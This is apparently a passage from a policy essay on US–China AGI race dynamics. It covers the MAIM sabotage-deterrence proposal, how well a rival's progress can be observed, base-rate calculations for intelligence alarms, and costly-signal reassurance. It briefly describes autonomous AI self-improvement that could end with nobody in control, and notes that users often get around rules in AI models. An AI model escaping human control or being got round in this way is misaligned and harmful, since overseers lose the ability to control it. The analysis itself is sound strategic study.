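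Gwern's argument against racing partly supports the view that an announcement would do little harm. If Chinese leaders think AGI is an American fantasy, they may let Washington chase it. Gwern imagines Xi declaring an emergency only after the United States has built AGI and demonstrated it.

The RAND model gives a less comforting result. If following is almost as good as leading, *B* is close to *A*. Raising *B* from 20 to 80 in the example cuts the gain from accelerating alone to 4, below even the lower cost of 10. China would then have a reason to hold back as long as it thought the chance of American restraint was above 40 percent, and a firm announcement could remove that reason.

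### The German bomb that did not exist

The original Manhattan Project began with a mistaken belief about a race with Germany. In August 1939, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. They had good reason to worry about Germany, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and Hitler was about to invade Poland. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941.

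By June 1942 the Germans had decided against a crash program to build an atomic bomb. Their experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and building one would have used materials and workers the army needed. The Americans kept racing and tested a bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany's surrender. They then used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious program either. The Soviet Union, with help from spies in the American project, tested its own in August 1949.

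Aschenbrenner draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history. He stresses how slowly the US government moved. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, at first received only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941. In 1939 nobody could safely assume that Germany would stay out of the race. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race wastes money and brings a dangerous weapon into the world sooner, but it may lose a war if it wrongly believes there is no race. This is a good argument for starting a program as insurance, but a much weaker one for continuing after the rival has dropped out.

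The Manhattan Project was also secret, and Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about it, so it does not show how a rival responds to an announcement. It does show how wrong capable people can be about whether they have a rival. If Washington made the same mistake about AGI in public, the country it had misjudged would hear about it at once.

### Chips, spending and the Apollo alternative

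Chinese officials could learn of an American crash program without an announcement. Aschenbrenner's version involves a trillion-dollar computing cluster, and a DX rating would push commercial chip buyers down the queue. *The Project* and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also treat Chinese espionage as an urgent problem, and the second considers it almost certain that China has penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, Beijing can learn how American AI is progressing whatever the president says.

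A government program might not stand out for its size. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that a program on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo would cost about $100 billion a year today. According to Abraham and colleagues, Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that private AI investment would approach $200 billion a year. An observer who looked only at spending might think the United States already has a crash program.

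But nobody can tell from a budget what the money is for. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, want a very large national AGI program but think its framing matters. They warn that comparing it to the Manhattan Project could set off a militarized race that the United States might lose. China is good at large construction projects and planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. It could also make up for some of its shortage of advanced chips by using older ones in greater numbers.

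Chessen and Martell propose an Apollo-style program instead, public and led by civilians. It would pay for safety research, new energy supplies and alternatives to today's AI methods, and help ordinary businesses adopt AI, perhaps through local advisers like those who teach farmers new techniques. American diplomats would also try to prevent a dangerous escalation with China. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would decide a conflict. They expect the advantage to go to the country that uses it best across its whole economy.

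Advocates cannot easily argue both that rivals ignore words and that a crash program should be presented as a peaceful Apollo program instead of a Manhattan Project. If China looks only at chips and spending, it will respond to a $100 billion Apollo program much as it would to a $100 billion Manhattan Project. If the peaceful framing helps, then China does respond to words, and a belligerent announcement can do harm.

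The Apollo version also differs in substance. China could observe open research and civilian uses directly, and they would be somewhat hard to fake. A suspicious official would still have reasons for doubt. Chessen and Martell point out that the original Apollo program produced guidance and propulsion technology with military uses, and they recommend their own program partly to enhance America's "global AI dominance". Such a program would not look harmless to Beijing, though it would probably cause less alarm than a secret military one.

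### Would a show of resolve deter China?

A declared program could be a costly signal, which rivals would tend to believe because multiyear contracts are hard to get out of. Supporters might also hope, as Schriver's fear of complacency suggests, that a determined United States would discourage its rival.

A credible announcement is not enough to keep a rival out of the race. In the payoffs above, if Washington is determined to race, Beijing's best reply is to race too. Abraham and colleagues also find that, in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. This is partly because they assume that one hurried program creates all of the shared danger and a second adds none. They note that this assumption could be changed. If a second program added enough risk, the other country might prefer to stay out.

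Aschenbrenner suggests a way to make losing the race more acceptable. The United States would build superintelligence with its closest allies and offer other countries, including nondemocracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use the technology offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

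Suppose China believed this offer, and that it raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 3. Holding back would then be worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*, and racing would be worth 2 + 3*p*, so holding back would be better whenever *p* was below one half. A firm American announcement, which brings *p* close to zero, would therefore lead China to hold back, even though its preferred outcome would still be to race alone.

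This argument depends on whether Beijing would believe the offer. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to enforce a ban on rival projects if necessary, and he has written that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." *Panda vs. Eagle*, which accepts much of his analysis but argues that cooperation would serve the United States better, notes that Ivanka Trump shared his essay. That would give Chinese readers reason to take the sentence as more than his personal opinion.

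Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. It could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, sell China the technology, or just enjoy faster growth until China caught up. An American government that had not chosen among these options could hardly reassure Beijing about its intentions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but thinks its leaders should plan from the start how they would use a lead. They would need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and avoid retaliation. She warns that this may prove impossible, in which case the project should be willing to give up the goal and turn to diplomacy.

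## The view that threatened sabotage would deter a crash program

An American lead would help Washington only if China let it grow, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would. But they think the hostility that a crash program would provoke could serve as a deterrent. If every government knew that its rivals would disable any project that threatened to dominate them, none would have much reason to start one. This idea is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

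### How MAIM would work

If the United States starts a large AI project, China must first learn that the project exists and where it is. Hendrycks expects satellites to make this easy. He added in an interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025) that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

China must then decide whether the project is a bid for dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one activity that would justify sabotage, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. It could turn a small lead into an enormous one or end with nobody in control.

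China threatens to disable the American project if it decides that the project is a bid for dominance. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), responses escalate from covert interference to physical attack, so China could show growing alarm before doing anything likely to start a war. The threat can deter American leaders only if they hear it and believe that China can carry it out.

China also has to follow the project's progress and know roughly when to act. It may attack something harmless if it acts too early, or wait until the project has produced a system that can protect itself. When all this works, American leaders conclude that China would wreck the project before it succeeded, so they stop before the point at which China would act. Hendrycks expects the two countries to keep competing over robots, chips and drones.

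MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's project before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that the threat can deter even if the saboteur remains anonymous, because a government that expects to lose its project has little reason to build it.

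### A forecast and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues make a forecast and a proposal. They forecast that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for superintelligence, because they will fear it and because today's data centers are big, fragile and poorly guarded. To make that situation safer, they propose that states discuss where their limits lie, build data centers far from cities, leave them open to disruption, and eventually inspect each other's. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper blurs the forecast and the proposal, and a defender of the paper conceded in an online reply that it could have been clearer.

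If the forecast is right, China will threaten to sabotage an American crash program even if American officials have never heard of MAIM. If the forecast is wrong but the proposal is sound, the two governments would have to set up the arrangement together, and neither has shown much interest in doing so. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might end up and did not claim that China was already thinking this way.

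Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* put rough numbers on the forecast in December 2025. Delaney gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI). If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American development by at least six months. If it caused such a delay, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

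His numbers also imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages the project and the United States refuses to back down, though he did not calculate this himself. By these estimates, which are one analyst's guesses, sabotage would lead to a standoff between nuclear powers two times in five.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for preventive war and judge its probability low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits poorly with MAIM, in which the country that is behind is expected to strike. It also suggests that the most dangerous announcement might come later, when a government says it has AGI and has to decide whether to let others catch up. However,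 their finding is about war, and covert sabotage might never lead to one.

The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND research, warned that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become could make those leaders readier to attack. The results of a series of RAND exercises, in which participants responded to the arrival of AGI, fit this worry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

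### What a rival could see

MAIM's weakest point may be the difficulty of observing a rival's progress, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He agrees that the US and China should watch each other's chips, computing power and data centers, but doubts that this would reveal how close either is to superintelligence. A better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much as hardware, and satellites can't detect either.

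His example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 required much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although they had been paying close attention to Chinese AI for years.

Speed would make the problem worse. If a project could go from promising to decisive in days, a rival might not finish analyzing the evidence in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, getting from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence takes months or years. The forecast matters because a spy agency could make several mistakes at that slower pace and still recover.

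Arnold also points out that there are many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites. China's task is still easier for now, because American companies guard their secrets badly and an open society is easier to spy on. American agencies can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but would find it harder to get inside the companies. So MAIM might restrain the United States more than China, which is not what American supporters of deterrence intend.

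Spying creates its own problems. A spy who can find out how far a project has got can often steal the work too, and the victim can't tell which he came to do. A country worried about sabotage would also have reason to feed its rivals false information so that it looks further behind than it is, and AI could help make that information convincing.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they say the race to superintelligence creates that danger with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve surveillance, but a government with bad information is less dangerous if it has not promised to attack based on it. They want to improve the information through inspections and other verification, which they argue governments will accept only once the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries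 allow each other observation flights over their territory. Arnold replies, in effect, that some of the tools the plan relies on do not exist yet and might arrive after the danger has passed its critical point.

### How often an alarm would be right

A simple calculation shows why decent intelligence may not be enough. Suppose a government suspects a group of states of running secret crash programs, and 10 percent of them actually are. Its indicators, such as unusual power use or the movements of researchers, detect 70 percent of the real programs but also give a false alarm for 20 percent of the states without one.

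Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 involve a secret program, and the indicators flag 70 of them. The other 900 are innocent, but the indicators flag 180 of those too. Only 70 of the 250 flagged cases, or 28 percent, therefore involve a secret program. The government detects most of the real programs, but it is wrong nearly three times out of four when it thinks it has found one, because innocent cases are so much more common.

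The absence of a signal is more informative, but not conclusive. The indicators show nothing in 750 cases, and a hidden program exists in 30 of those, so the chance of a program is still 4 percent. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a program despite silence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 28% | 4% |
| False alarms fall from 20% to 5% | 61% | 3% |
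| Better hiding cuts detection from 70% to 40% | 18% | 8% |
| Suspicion starts at 5% instead of 10% | 16% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. A second, independent indicator would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and also raised an alarm, the chance of a real program would rise from 28 to about 58 percent. But real indicators are seldom independent. A large commercial data center uses a lot of power and employs many researchers, so it could set off both indicators.

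Whether a government should act on an alarm depends on how bad it thinks a rival's success would be compared with the consequences of an attack. If success would be *k* times as bad, and sabotage always works (a generous assumption), attacking is the better choice when the chance of a real program is above 1/*k*. This means *k* must be above about 3.6 if the alarm is right 28 percent of the time, but only above about 1.6 if it is right 61 percent of the time.

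A leader who considers domination 30 times as bad as the consequences of an attack would therefore strike on a 4 percent chance, even without an alarm. Arnold describes the same pressure on a frightened government, which can wait for better information or attack now. The worse it thinks defeat would be, the stronger its reason to attack now. Its rival can work this out and may decide to attack first. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes the threat of sabotage credible, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

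### Where the line would be

Even with perfect knowledge of a project, China would not know when to act. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious line, the launch of a missile, but Wildeford and Delaney think AI has no equivalent. The United States could approach superintelligence in small steps, each barely larger than the last, and no single step would be worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. They think this would clearly justify disruption. But a company may hand its research over to AI gradually. If people still approve every experiment but understand only half of them, it is hard to say whether the research is fully autonomous. Wildeford and Delaney's worry about small steps therefore applies to this line too.

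*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to dangerous AI development, points out that this view assumes outsiders can monitor and interrupt progress at some level early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Its author, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion, in which AI improves AI, might finish within days or weeks, leaving too little time to interrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that governments could in that case use better inspections to enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety.

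They also deny that a line must be exact to deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and rivals seem reluctant to test the threat. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has published exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew its aircraft would never be shot down.

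Vague threats can deter, but a government might not know that its own researchers had crossed the line, whereas everyone recognizes a blackout or a jet's intrusion once it has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves rule out "AGI" as a threshold because it is too vague to shape a rival's expectations. A Chinese planner could not have learned from the congressional commission's recommendation how close its AGI program would come to an intelligence recursion.

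### Would the threat restrain anyone?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so the state may as well try.

Suppose Washington values success at 100, thinks there is an 80 percent chance that China would wreck the project, and would lose 10 in wasted money if it did. Trying is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10, or 12, and giving up is worth nothing. At those odds, the threat would deter Washington only if it stood to lose more than 25 from a wrecked project. China would need to threaten damage beyond the project itself, which could easily start a war, or make sabotage so likely that Washington had almost nothing left to gain.

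Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a project. The builder would have to divert money from research to protection. If China objected most strongly to an intelligence recursion, the builder might choose a slower method. If the builder went on regardless, protecting its facilities and refusing inspections, its rivals would have clear evidence of hostile intent.

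That last inference is doubtful, because a government with no wish to dominate anyone would also protect its data centers if a rival had threatened to disable them. MAIM would make such precautions more common among these governments, so the precautions would be weaker evidence that a state seeks dominance.

The United States might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and they think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat to show that vague lines work. If it has deterred attacks on the American power grid, it might also deter attacks on an American AI project. China would be threatening to attack and the United States to retaliate, and the outcome would depend on which government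 backed down.

Most governments regard training an AI model as normal business, which also favors the builder. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds it unclear how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate, or even whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may happen, but rivals would respond to a crash program announced next year according to the attitudes they hold then.

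### The argument in 2026

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, offered an alternative early in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides staying ready to launch one. MAIM would also reward a state for hurrying, because one that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

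He would have Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would keep up in AI, improve its intelligence about China, and prepare its whole society for accidents and misuse. It would also hide, scatter and defend parts of its AI industry, so that nobody could expect to disable the industry in a single attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts resilience ahead of either winning the race or slowing it.

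Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers total dominance. That would remove most of the case for MAIM. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack would carry little weight, because a frightened government could quickly break it. Scattered and hidden facilities would also make it harder for China to check that the United States was not secretly racing. Mazarr treats promises as a start, and admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

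In September 2026, an American think tank publicly discussed sabotage, and a Chinese newspaper responded. *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who once worked in the White House, covered what the United States might do if China were about to get AGI first. The options ranged from spying and cyberattack to bombing. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wanted Washington to start working out what intelligence would justify such steps, so even someone willing to consider them thought the question of evidence was still open.

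He called missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, but the headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented him as recommending them. The article raised the question of whether China would then be entitled to bomb American data centers for the same reason, which is roughly what MAIM assumes.

Beijing replied through *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times. It called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and described the report as an extreme form of American technological hegemony. It stressed the think tank's close ties to the US government, citing Stokes's White House job and a founder's government career, and warned that such ideas could become policy. It also said the report showed how urgent international cooperation on AI had become.

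A newspaper commentary does not show what Chinese leaders privately think, and Stokes proposed keeping China from getting ahead, not a balance in which both countries held back. Still, MAIM depends on the threatened state understanding that it will be left alone if it stops at a certain point. Global Times presented the American proposal as plain aggression, with no sign that China could avoid attack by accepting some limit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer those who call sabotage coercive by arguing that bidding for total power is the aggression and stopping it is self-defense. A Chinese government that did not believe it was making such a bid would find that argument insulting.

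### What declarations do to the threat

If Washington announced a crash program, China would know that one existed but would still have to estimate how far it had progressed. Suppose China thought there was a 10 percent chance that the program had begun an intelligence recursion, and its indicators of progress were as accurate as those in the example. An alarm that the recursion had begun would again be correct only 28 percent of the time.

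The announcement would also give China a target for sabotage, since a named program has a budget, a director and probably a site. The technology has no obvious red line that would trigger sabotage, so Chinese officials might even treat the announcement as one. Hendrycks and Khoja would advise them to wait for something more dangerous. Washington could make waiting easier if it ruled out an intelligence recursion when it announced the program and let China verify this.

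A government that expects sabotage may prefer not to announce its program. Delaney observes that if the United States expected China to attack, and expected to have to back down afterward, its best policy might be not to race, or not to race visibly. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a determined government a reason to hide its project instead of abandoning it. Hendrycks's confidence in satellites may be justified as long as training requires enormous data centers, but Wildeford and Delaney think that spreading the work over many sites or putting it underground could eventually weaken that constraint.

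Suppose a rival sabotages whenever it gets an alarm. In the original example, a state with a secret program faces a 70 percent chance of sabotage and a state without one faces 20 percent, so running the program adds 50 points of risk. If better hiding cuts the chance of detection to 40 percent, running the program adds only 20 points. An honest state would then be nearly as well off cheating, and it could fairly complain that restraint had not protected it.

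The most useful cover for a hidden project would be a renunciation that the rival believed, and it would work best on a rival that wanted to avoid a needless war. If the promise halved the chance China gave to a hidden American project, from 10 to 5 percent, China would expect an alarm to be right only 16 percent of the time. It would then attack only if it thought American success would be at least 6.4 times as bad as the consequences of attacking, up from 3.6. Some leaders who would have acted on the alarm before the promise would now ignore it, even though the program was real and the indicators had not changed.

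A true renunciation would lower suspicion without ending it. Even if the indicators showed nothing, China would still see about a 2 percent chance of a secret program. The indicators would also continue to raise false alarms in one innocent case out of five. China might reasonably give a sincere American government the benefit of the doubt the first time, but after several alarms it would have trouble telling false alarms from signs of a real program.

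Washington could make the promise more believable by leaving its large data centers exposed, away from cities and open to inspection. This would be a costly signal, because a government planning to dominate China would be leaving its best weapon where China could attack it. MAIM's supporters recommend something similar, while Mazarr advises nearly the opposite, which is to hide and scatter the data centers. The signal would reassure China only about the data centers it knew about.

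## The view that forswearing a crash program would reassure rivals

If China would race only because it expects the United States to race, Washington might prevent the race by promising not to run a crash program. Beijing would have less to fear, and so less reason to speed up its own work, steal technology or prepare sabotage. But it would be hard to make the promise believable. Most research on reassurance concludes that a state must give something up before a suspicious rival will trust it, though there is also a respectable case for making a promise without giving anything up.

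### Restraint as a way to avoid war

Patell and Guest examine the problem in detail, although the promise they have in mind is that the United States would not use powerful AI to "trample" other countries, their word for threatening a state's survival. Promising not to build such AI lies outside their study. Most of what they write about credibility applies to that promise too, and it has an advantage that theirs lacks, because a state cannot misuse a weapon it does not have. (In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, from a Washington think tank, "restraint" means something broader, a more sparing American foreign policy.)

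Proponents of forswearing a crash program want to prevent a preventive war, in which a rival attacks before the United States becomes too strong to resist. They argue that Washington need not remove the rival's fear completely. Chinese leaders would feel threatened enough to attack only if they believed that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that it would use that advantage to trample China.

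Suppose they put the chances of these at 50, 40 and 50 percent, each conditional on the ones before it. The overall danger is then 10 percent, so they attack if their threshold is 8 percent. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure, from 50 to 30 percent, the danger would fall to 6 percent and they would wait, even though they still saw a 30 percent chance that a dominant America would trample them. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would need to trust the promise only until then.

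Patell and Guest think the measures they propose would probably fall short if Chinese leaders were sure both that the advantage was coming and that Washington meant to abuse it. They also reject the complaint that reassuring an adversary is a needless concession, because a war with China would be terrible for the United States even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

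### Steps small enough to risk and large enough to prove something

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought rivals could build trust a little at a time. In 1961 he argued to a student group that every Cold War move produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). If the superpowers mirrored each other's threats, they might also mirror concessions.

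Osgood set out the resulting plan in a 1962 book and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. As Matthew Bunn describes it in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), one side makes a concession without waiting for a treaty. The concession should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side making it, but large enough to convince the other that something has changed. If the other side responds in kind, the first makes a bigger concession. If it doesn't, the first can take back what it gave. In a version for AI, Washington might renounce a crash program, wait for China to do the same, and then invite Chinese inspectors into one large data center.

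But a hostile state can also take small, reversible steps without losing much. Charles Glaser, a political scientist, looked for steps it would find harder to take. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) summarizes his argument that a state can reveal peaceful intentions through its military policy, for example by cutting its forces or choosing weapons that are mainly useful for defense. An expansionist state loses much more by doing this than a peaceful state does, because it gives up conquests it wanted.

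Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) gives a general condition for reassurance. Two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A later version of his model has two rounds. Both players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round, and after the first, each sees what the other did.

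Yoder and Haynes ran this game in a laboratory for small sums of money. In the second round, a benign player received $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. A hostile player had the top two payments reversed, and so earned the most by defecting against a cooperator. The first round used the same payments multiplied by a number *s*, which set the stakes.

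Suppose each player sees a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and expects only benign players to cooperate in the first round.

- A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up *s*/3 dollars in the first round, whatever the other does. In the second, it has a one in three chance of meeting a benign player it can fool, which would earn it about 67 cents more. The pretense is therefore worth 2/9 of a dollar on average, and it pays only if *s* is below 2/3.
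- A benign player has the same 2/9 to gain from showing what it is. But it risks only *s*/9 on average in the first round, because it also likes mutual cooperation better than exploiting a partner. It will cooperate as long as *s* is below 2.

Between 2/3 and 2, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so cooperation identifies them. Below 2/3, hostile players would imitate them, and above 2, benign players would be too frightened to cooperate.

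This weakens the case for small first steps in AI. If superintelligence offered near-total power, the last round would be worth far more than anything Washington could risk today, and *s* would be close to zero. A hostile government would willingly open one data center to inspectors if that helped it win that power later. Osgood's method looks more promising for ordinary AI competition, where the prize is smaller and there is time for the steps to grow.

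Real people also trust each other less than Kydd's model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 321 players, almost all undergraduates. As predicted, cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when more was at stake. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But even at the stakes where benign pairs cooperated most often, both players cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 54 percent when players knew that each opponent had a two in three chance of being benign. When the chance was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at medium stakes.

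Students playing for a dollar are a poor proxy for heads of state, but it is hard to see why leaders whose countries are at risk would be more trusting.

### What a pledge does to a rival's confidence

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the American government prefers mutual restraint to racing. Washington then pledges not to start a crash program, which requires no sacrifice. A government that prefers restraint would make such a pledge 80 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would still make it 60 percent of the time, since it might make China less vigilant.

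Out of 100 such governments, 40 are sincere, and 32 of those make the pledge. The other 60 are insincere, and 36 of those make it. So 32 of the 68 pledges come from sincere governments, and Beijing's confidence rises from 40 percent to only 47 percent.

Suppose the pledge requires real sacrifices. Fewer sincere governments make it, say 60 percent, but only 10 percent of insincere ones do. That gives 24 sincere pledges and 6 insincere ones, so confidence that a pledge is sincere rises to 80 percent. This exceeds the two thirds Beijing needed to hold back in the earlier trust dilemma.

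| Beijing's confidence beforehand | After a free pledge | After a costly pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 60% |
| 40% | 47% | 80% |
| 60% | 67% | 90% |

Whether a pledge reassures Beijing depends heavily on how likely Beijing already thought it was that the other government was sincere. If Beijing starts at 20 percent, even the costly pledge is not enough. If it starts at 60 percent, the free pledge brings it exactly to the threshold, so words alone could persuade a slightly more trusting government. If it starts at 40 percent, a pledge succeeds only if sincere governments are more than three times as likely to make it as insincere ones. They are six times as likely to make the costly pledge, but only a third more likely to make the free one.

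The 80 percent figure also slightly overstates the chance of American restraint, because it measures Beijing's confidence that Washington *prefers* mutual restraint, whereas the threshold concerns whether Washington will actually hold back. A sincere American government might still race if it feared China. If sincere governments held back only 80 percent of the time, and insincere ones never did, the chance of American restraint would be 64 percent, just below what Beijing needs. One country's renunciation may therefore achieve little until the other responds in kind, which is a good argument for Osgood's insistence on reciprocity.

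A pledge with burdensome terms, such as inspections, can also hurt a sincere government that does not make it. If everyone knows the pledge is available and Washington stays silent, Beijing's confidence drops from 40 to 23 percent. A president who preferred restraint but could not get inspections through Congress would look worse than before anyone proposed them.

Experimental evidence suggests that small sacrifices may do little to make a country's word more believable. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asked 1,707 American adults to judge a country's threat to go to war over territory. The country had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, in one of four forms. In three of them, including costs already paid and costs due only if the country backed down, people found the threat no more believable at 2 than at 0, but much more believable at 10. In the fourth,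 the country would get the cost back if it kept its word, and even a small cost made the threat more believable. The experiment tested threats, so its results may not carry over to promises of restraint, but it gives reason to doubt that a pledge with only a small cost would reassure rivals.

### Sacrifices that an insincere state would also make

The calculation assumes that insincere governments would usually refuse to make the sacrifice. Patell and Guest show that this assumption can fail when a government stands to gain domination. Suppose a preventive war would hurt each side by 30, and that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive American government but adds nothing for a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 30 to prevent the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because it would avoid the war and then get to dominate. If Washington simply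 burned money to prove its good faith, an aggressive government would be willing to burn at least as much as a restrained one.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, since a government that keeps its word never incurs it. If the penalty is above 100, even an aggressive government is better off keeping the promise. Both kinds of government would then make the promise, so China would not learn which kind it faced, but it would be safe from either.

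A promise not to build can create a similar penalty if inspectors check it. Suppose they would find a hidden program 90 percent of the time and have it shut down. An insincere government that made the promise would have a one in ten chance of a prize worth 100, for an average of 10. If it could get 40 from an open race, it would refuse to promise, and Beijing would learn something important from the refusal. If refusing would bring war, it would sign and hope to hide the program. The optimistic 10 percent figure for insincere pledges is therefore plausible when the alternative is a race, but not when the rival is about to attack. In that case, any reassurance would have to come from the inspectors.

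Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They think verification has worked before under those conditions. Their expectation is more plausible for one enormous government site than for companies that run chatbots and pursue superintelligence in the same buildings.

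Patell and Guest also model the chance, *q*, that a restrained government turns aggressive before the technology arrives. China should wait only if *q* is no greater than the harm of a preventive war divided by the harm of domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, a chance of more than 10 percent that Washington will change its mind is reason enough to attack, even if China completely believes the current president. A promise not to build the technology is somewhat more reassuring than a promise not to abuse it, because a new president would have to start the program first, and China might have time to notice. That advantage shrinks if American companies have kept developing the technology in the meantime.

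### What Washington could offer

Patell and Guest discuss many measures. They designed most of them for a United States that already has powerful AI, but several could also support a renunciation. The table lists the main ones.

| Measure | How it might reassure China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact gives fresh evidence of American aims | Private assurances are cheap talk |
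| Rules in AI models | American systems would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users often get around such rules, and outsiders cannot easily check them |
| Limits built into chips | Hardware would block especially threatening abilities | It may take years to develop, and general research can still produce weapons |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Their past conduct suggests how they would use power | Foreigners may not see that record, and power may change people |
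| Stronger powers for Congress | A president would find it harder to attack without warning | New weapons may fall outside the law's definitions |
| American assets held abroad | Washington would lose them if it broke its word | A dominant America might not need them, or could take them back |
| Weapons that fire only in defense | They could not start a war | Either side might fool their sensors |

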